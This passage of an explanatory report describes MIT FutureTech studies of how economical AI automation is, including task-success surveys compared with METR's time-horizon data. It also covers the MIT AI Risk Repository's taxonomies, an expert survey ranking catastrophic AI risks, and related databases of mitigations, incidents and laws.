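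Here *δ* is the share of the worker's time spent looking, *a* is the accuracy the firm pays for, *r*(*a*) is the share of that looking time AI saves at that accuracy, and *κ*(*a*) is the cost of the AI. Savings grow roughly in line with the uncertainty the system removes, while *κ* rises ever more steeply as accuracy increases. At some point another gain in accuracy costs more than the labour it saves, and for many tasks the firm reaches that point well before full automation.

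Li and colleagues used entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to estimate *r*(*a*) because psychologists have found that the time people take to choose rises in proportion to it. Suppose a radiologist must choose among 16 equally likely findings, which is 4 bits of entropy. A system that narrows the list to four leaves 2 bits, so it saves about half the time. Tasks with many separate decisions, each with many possible answers, have more entropy and are harder to automate fully.

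Li and colleagues asked 3,778 people with expertise in the tasks how accurately they must be done, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to break each task into separate decisions. They found that if each firm builds its own system, the work worth automating accounts for about 11 percent of the pay for exposed tasks. Most of the saving came from partial automation.

The 2024 figure of 23 percent and the 2026 figure of 11 percent measure different things, so the drop does not mean that automation has become less attractive. Suppose a task costs a firm $100,000 a year, looking takes up 60 percent of the time, and a worthwhile system would save 70 percent of that time. The 2024 method counts the whole $100,000 as worth automating once the system is cheaper than the worker. The 2026 method counts only the labour saved, which is $42,000. The newer study also uses new scaling experiments and a new survey, so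 the two percentages do not show how much the economics changed between the studies.

### A survey of text tasks

For language models, which firms can rent without building anything, the group studied the quality of the work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026, revised in July), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues had workers judge AI output on 6,648 O*NET tasks. The researchers started with the tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10 percent of the time, about 63 percent of the database. GPT-5 then wrote realistic, self-contained assignments of about 150 words. Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered in up to 700 words.

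The raters had at least six months' experience in the occupation and did not know the answers came from AI. They gave 60,845 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more counted as success, meaning a manager would accept the answer without edits. The models succeeded 60 percent of the time. They at least matched an average worker (8 or more) 49.7 percent of the time and did better than one (9) 27 percent of the time.

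Mertens and colleagues then fitted a success-duration curve, which relates the share of tasks AI completes acceptably to the time a person needs for them:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(time)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Time has to be in minutes for the formula to give the survey's average of 60 percent for the median task, which takes a person 165 minutes. Time in hours would give 71 percent.

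| Time a person needs | Log-odds | Odds | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.75 | 2.1 to 1 | 68% |
| 100 minutes | 0.48 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) | 0.21 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |

AI's success rate is only 13 percentage points lower on tasks that are a hundred times as long. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a "rising tide", because better models raise success rates on tasks of all lengths at once. In a "crashing wave", AI would go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a particular length. Success rates varied more by occupation, from 49.8 percent on legal tasks to 69 percent on the written parts of installation and repair work.

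The best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. In the fitted trend, the odds of success multiply by about 1.5 each year. At that rate, odds of 1.5 to 1 (60 percent) would reach about 14 to 1 (93 percent) in five and a half years. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88 to 97 percent by 2030 across tasks of different lengths.

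They call this an upper bound because money for computing may run short and algorithms may improve more slowly, but it holds only if progress doesn't speed up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a recent acceleration on three measures, but all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The survey includes no model released after August 2025, so it can't show whether progress on office work has sped up too.

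### Why METR found a steeper curve

Data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had shown a faster fall in success as tasks got longer. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks and used the same kind of curve to calculate each model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. When Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data, they got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as the slope from their own survey. With that slope, a model that succeeded on 68 percent of 10-minute tasks, as in the survey, would succeed on 42 percent of 100-minute tasks and 20 percent of 1,000-minute tasks.

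METR's update of November 2026 added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that in METR's original plot, the length of task that leading models could complete had doubled every four months, and that some abilities have continued to improve exponentially. Models did less well on work that called for judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

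The survey's doubling time of 2.7 months is even shorter than the four months in METR's original plot, largely because the survey's curve is nearly flat. When a nearly flat curve rises a little, the point where it crosses 60 percent moves far to the right, toward longer tasks. On a curve with METR's slope, the same yearly gain in the odds of success would double the task length only every nine or ten months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

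The choice of tasks explains some of the gap between the slopes, but probably not much. METR included tasks that take a person seconds, which models almost always get right, but METR's slope is still −0.99 without the shortest tasks. Subject matter does not fully explain the gap either, since the survey's computing and mathematics tasks have a slope of −0.29. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily at other lengths. Most of the survey's tasks take between one and ten hours, where METR's curve is steep.

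Poor estimates of how long tasks take would flatten the survey's curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to produce the whole difference, which Mertens and colleagues consider implausible. METR's task times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that plausible errors in them could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent.

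Scoring is a more likely cause. A program that checks code rejects it for one fatal bug, and longer programs have more places for bugs. A person reading a plan or report may miss a mistake or accept the work despite it. *Rising Tides May Not Lift All Boats*, a Thinking Aides blog post on the survey's first version, suggested that raters might also be tired or charitable when they judge long tasks. Mertens and colleagues threw out about 43 percent of the data they first collected because of poor quality, but they didn't check the ratings against answers known to be right or wrong. Human graders are not always lenient. METR's staff rejected every AI-designed evaluation, though they were judging work they would have had to use themselves.

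The format of the tasks probably matters most. A tenth of the survey's assignments would take a worker 25 hours or more, yet the model received everything it needed in about 150 words and replied in at most 700. Much of a worker's 25 hours may go to finding information, opening files and talking to colleagues, none of which the model had to do. If so, the long tasks were much shorter for the model than for the worker, and its success rate would hardly fall as the time a worker needed increased. Whole projects are much harder. *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), MIT FutureTech's April announcement of the survey, cited findings that AI was still failing at more than 95 percent of remote freelance projects.

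METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts extrapolated from METR's results with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the forecast lengths were 33 and 41 times those the companies had observed.

Both curves can therefore be accurate for the work they cover. The flat curve describes written answers to well-specified requests, and an employer who wants to hand over a long project should expect results closer to METR's curve. In Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens warned against reading the success rates as the share of tasks that firms can or should automate today.

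### Wages and the cost of checking

What automation does to the people in a job depends on which of their tasks it takes. David Autor, an economist at MIT, and Neil Thompson studied more than 300 US occupations between 1980 and 2018 in *Expertise* (2025). They judged how much expertise each task requires from the wording of its description, on the principle that specialised terms signal specialised knowledge. MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor* gives two of their cases, both of them jobs that were highly exposed to computers:

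| Occupation | What computers took over | Real hourly wage | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | The simpler tasks | Up nearly 40% | Down by a third |
| Inventory clerks | The most expert tasks | Down 13% | More than doubled |

Automating the simple tasks in a job raises wages because fewer people are qualified for the work that remains, while automating the expert tasks lowers wages because more people can compete for the job. Thompson's example of expert tasks being automated is taxi driving, where satellite navigation replaced knowledge of the streets, though ride-hailing apps arrived at about the same time and also brought in new drivers. An exposure score would be the same in either case, so it can't predict whether wages will rise or fall.

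Thompson and Damian Saccocio, who coordinates the group's partnerships, brought the cost and quality studies together in a November 2026 *Fortune* article, *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI*. They argued that firms will adopt AI when its full cost per task, including review and correction, is lower than a person's. A general-purpose model is far cheaper to start using than a custom vision system, so the bakery's problem of upfront cost largely disappears. But the best models in the survey produced usable work only about two-thirds of the time, so someone has to check their output for work that isn't usable.

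Suppose a task takes a worker 90 minutes and a model gets it right 70 percent of the time. If checking the model's work takes 15 minutes and the worker redoes every failure from scratch, the task takes 42 minutes on average. If checking takes an hour, the average is 87 minutes, a saving of only 3 minutes. A large firm can spread the cost of building a vision system over many workers, but it has to pay for checking on every task. The price of running models is falling several-fold a year, but firms still have to pay human reviewers, so checking will make up a growing share of the cost until models are reliable enough to need less of it.

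## The AI Risk Repository

MIT FutureTech's studies of chips, algorithms and labour use units such as FLOPs, dollars and minutes, but risks from AI have no obvious unit. The people who write about these risks also don't share a vocabulary. "Privacy" can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to a government using AI to watch its citizens, and different writers give the same problem different names. A company that works from one list of risks can miss a danger that appears on another, and a regulator can't easily tell whether two companies' safety plans cover the same risks.

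Peter Slattery of MIT FutureTech led a team that gathered existing lists of AI risks and sorted their contents into a common scheme. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) released *The AI Risk Repository* in August 2024, and a revised version appeared in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026. The repository consists of a public database, now with 1,725 risks from 74 documents, and two taxonomies, or sets of categories, for sorting them. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for the work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Team* page lists Slattery as the initiative's engagement lead and Alexander Saeri, who also works at the University of Queensland, as its director.

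### How the team found the risks

The team looked for documents that propose their own broad classification of AI risks. They left out documents limited to one industry, country or type of risk, and anything not in English. In April 2024 they searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven preprint servers. Later citation searches and suggestions from experts brought the total to 17,288 records.

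Two reviewers labelled a random sample of records as relevant or irrelevant. A machine-learning program then learned from their labels and moved likely matches to the front of the queue. The reviewers planned to stop only after meeting several conditions, including finding four papers they already knew to be important and then going through 50 records in a row without a new match. The program put one of the four papers several thousand places down the queue, which the team blamed on a bug. After they switched to a different model, the paper came up almost at once.

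The reviewers screened 7,945 records and left the other 9,343 unread. They then read 91 documents in full and accepted 43. The database search found 21 of these and the other 22 came from citations and experts, so a keyword search alone would have missed about half.

For each risk, the team recorded the name, description and page number from the document, keeping the original wording where they could. Users can therefore check an entry against its source.

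The first version of the repository had 777 risks from 43 documents (*Who Sees the Risk?*, 2025). Later versions added 13 documents in December 2024, 9 in April 2025 and 9 in December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The number of risks more than doubled, partly because the added documents supplied about 31 risks each, compared with about 18 each for the first 43. The database's growth is therefore not a measure of how much more dangerous AI has become.

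### Two ways to sort a risk

Some of the documents classify risks by how they arise and others by the harm they do. Slattery and colleagues could not fit both approaches into one scheme, so they made two. For each, they took a published taxonomy, tried to classify a sample of entries with it, changed whatever didn't fit and tried again. Both schemes went through three rounds of changes.

The causal taxonomy began as Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 list of ways in which AI could become dangerous, which separated danger that people create on purpose or by mistake from danger that comes from the environment or from the AI itself. The coders found "cause" too vague to apply and replaced it with separate questions about who acts and whether they mean to. The final version asks three questions about each risk:

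| Question | Answers, with share of entries |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk? | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
| Intent: is the risk an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing: when does the risk occur? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

"Other" covers entries that are unclear or that combine two answers. The most common set of answers, at 18 percent of entries, is a person deliberately causing harm with a system already in use.

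The domain taxonomy sorts risks by type of harm. It grew out of a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, which had six areas. Many entries about unreliable or uncontrollable systems fitted none of them, so the team added a seventh. They also added subdomains for security attacks, competition between developers and failures of regulation, and later one for risks from AI systems interacting with each other. The result has seven domains and 24 subdomains:

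| Domain | Subdomains, with share of documents that mention each | Share of entries | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination 63%, toxic content 33%, unequal performance across groups 16% | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy 56%, security vulnerabilities and attacks 34% | 13% | 67% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information 37%, loss of a shared reality 16% | 5% | 47% |
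| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance 51%, cyberattacks and weapons 60%, fraud and manipulation 37% | 16% | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance 33%, loss of human agency 34% | 7% | 52% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Centralised power 41%, inequality and worse jobs 44%, devalued human effort 32%, competitive dynamics 21%, governance failure 27%, environmental harm 38% | 19% | 77% |
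| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals 49%, dangerous capabilities 26%, lack of capability or robustness 56%, lack of transparency 30%, AI welfare and rights 3%, multi-agent risks 7% | 26% | 78% |

One entry warns that the set of software tools used to build language models "is complex and could bring threats to the developed LLM". The team coded its entity as "other", because either a person or an AI system could exploit the tools. The entry doesn't say whether anyone would do so on purpose, so by the team's definitions its intent is also "other". Timing is harder to code, because a flaw in the tools gets into the model during development, but an attacker might not use it until the model is in service. The first fact suggests "before deployment", but a risk that spans both phases counts as "other". The entry belongs in the subdomain for security vulnerabilities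 and attacks, whose description mentions such tools.

### What the counts can show

The counts are most useful for finding gaps. The median document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none covers them all. Only two documents mention the welfare of AI systems, and only five mention multi-agent risks. A company or regulator that relies on a single document is likely to overlook most of the subdomains.

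The counts are much less useful for judging which risks matter. Writers borrow from each other, and some publish the same ideas more than once. Three of the 74 documents are by Weidinger and colleagues, and two of those cover the same 13 subdomains. The totals also depend on how finely each writer divides a subject. Competitive dynamics, in which developers race each other and release unsafe systems, appears in three times as many documents as multi-agent risks. But it has 1 percent of the entries, compared with 3 percent for multi-agent risks, probably because one 2025 report covers only multi-agent risks and lists them in detail.

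The total of 1,725 entries overstates the number of risks. Slattery and colleagues excluded 87 entries from the causal coding because they did not fit the definition of a risk, including one that read only "Governance - Regulation". The team could place 1,506 entries in the domain taxonomy and 1,480 in the causal one.

Coding also takes judgement. One person coded each entry and consulted the team about difficult ones. Each entry goes into only one domain, even though the domains overlap. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could count as misinformation or misuse. The team has not tested whether outside coders would make the same choices. It acknowledges that many risks come from people and AI systems acting together, which a choice between "human" and "AI" captures poorly. Small differences between categories therefore mean little. The paper's text lists socioeconomic harm as the most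 common domain, but AI system safety is one percentage point higher in its table.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) objects that the repository has no main category for identity governance, the control of accounts and permissions that AI systems use inside an organisation. A scheme built from existing lists will tend to include such problems late, because several writers have to describe a problem before it stands out in the data. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which presents a competing scheme, argues more broadly that most work on AI risk taxonomies is theoretical and offers no path to real audits. Slattery and colleagues recommend their subdomains as a checklist for design reviews. A checklist can remind an auditor to look for discrimination, but it doesn't specify a test or a passing score.

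### Asking experts which risks are worst

The repository doesn't record how likely a risk is or how much harm it would do, so Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 subdomains for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design.

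The experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it could cause in the five years to September 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. The experts did this twice, first assuming that organisations and governments add no new AI precautions, then assuming that they take "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones.

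These five risks had the highest average severity without new precautions:

| Risk | Share of repository entries | Severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance with pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 5% | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 1% | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 5% | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralised power | 4% | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
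| False information | 3% | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The severity scores are too close to rank the five. In these experts' opinion, though, how often a risk is mentioned is a poor guide to how severe it is. For example, toxic content is not among the five, although it accounts for 8 percent of the repository's entries, more than any of them.

Without new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic precautions, five stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. One disaster could count under several headings, so adding these figures would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, which the experts did not estimate.

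They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility for prevention to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The most vulnerable sectors were information, finance and national security.

The percentages are averages of opinions, and the experts disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes. Specialists in a risk often consider extreme outcomes more likely than experienced forecasters do. Of the 826 experts whose invitations the researchers could track, 20 percent took part, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a long survey about it. Only 34 members of the panel claimed expertise in environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10 percent.

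The definition of catastrophe also raises the estimates. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, a much lower threshold than a million deaths. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. Saeri and colleagues report that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but estimates of 10 percent and 1 percent would also agree by that standard.

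The ranking also depends on the question. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth by severity but eighth when all the experts chose up to three risks that worried them most. The study provides little information about the welfare of AI systems, because its scale of harms didn't include harm to an AI. The researchers also didn't specify what "pragmatic" precautions would be, so each expert may have imagined different ones. A government therefore can't use the drop from 21.5 to 12 percent for dangerous capabilities to decide which precaution to adopt.

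### Databases of precautions, incidents and laws

The project has a separate database of precautions. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, collected 831 of them from 13 documents and sorted them into 23 subcategories under four headings: governance and oversight, technical and security measures, operational processes, and transparency and accountability. Nearly half came from two documents, one from the US standards institute NIST and one from the British government. The researchers again found that documents used terms inconsistently. "Red teaming", for example, usually means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, but the documents disagreed about who should do it and how. The team tried using language models to extract the precautions but gave up because the models sometimes invented, merged or omitted them. The database lists what people have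 proposed but doesn't measure how well it works.

The project also runs the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which sorts reported incidents by cause, type of harm and severity. The tracker's classification includes both of the repository's taxonomies. These taxonomies are also among several schemes available in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). Incidents can help check what researchers expect. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the mix of risks in the repository with reported incidents and with the risks that developers disclose about their own models.

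The MIT AI Risk Initiative also maps laws and policies, and released an update in April 2026. The map covers more than 1,000 documents from an archive at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) explains that each document receives 1 to 3 points for how fully it discusses each of the 24 subdomains and each of 14 sectors. Good coverage requires clear, specific references and several sentences of description. A law can therefore score highly without reducing the risks it discusses. Many of the documents are proposals that never took effect.

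Some software for managing AI risk draws on the repository. *GAF-Guard* (2025) describes Risk Atlas Nexus, an open-source toolkit that combines the repository's content with risk lists from IBM and NIST and links them to tests and controls. The Unified Control Framework, whose lead author works at the AI governance company Credo AI, is one of the 13 documents in the precautions database. It recommends a system for checking a model's alignment to control the risk of "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which is the exact name of a subdomain in the repository.
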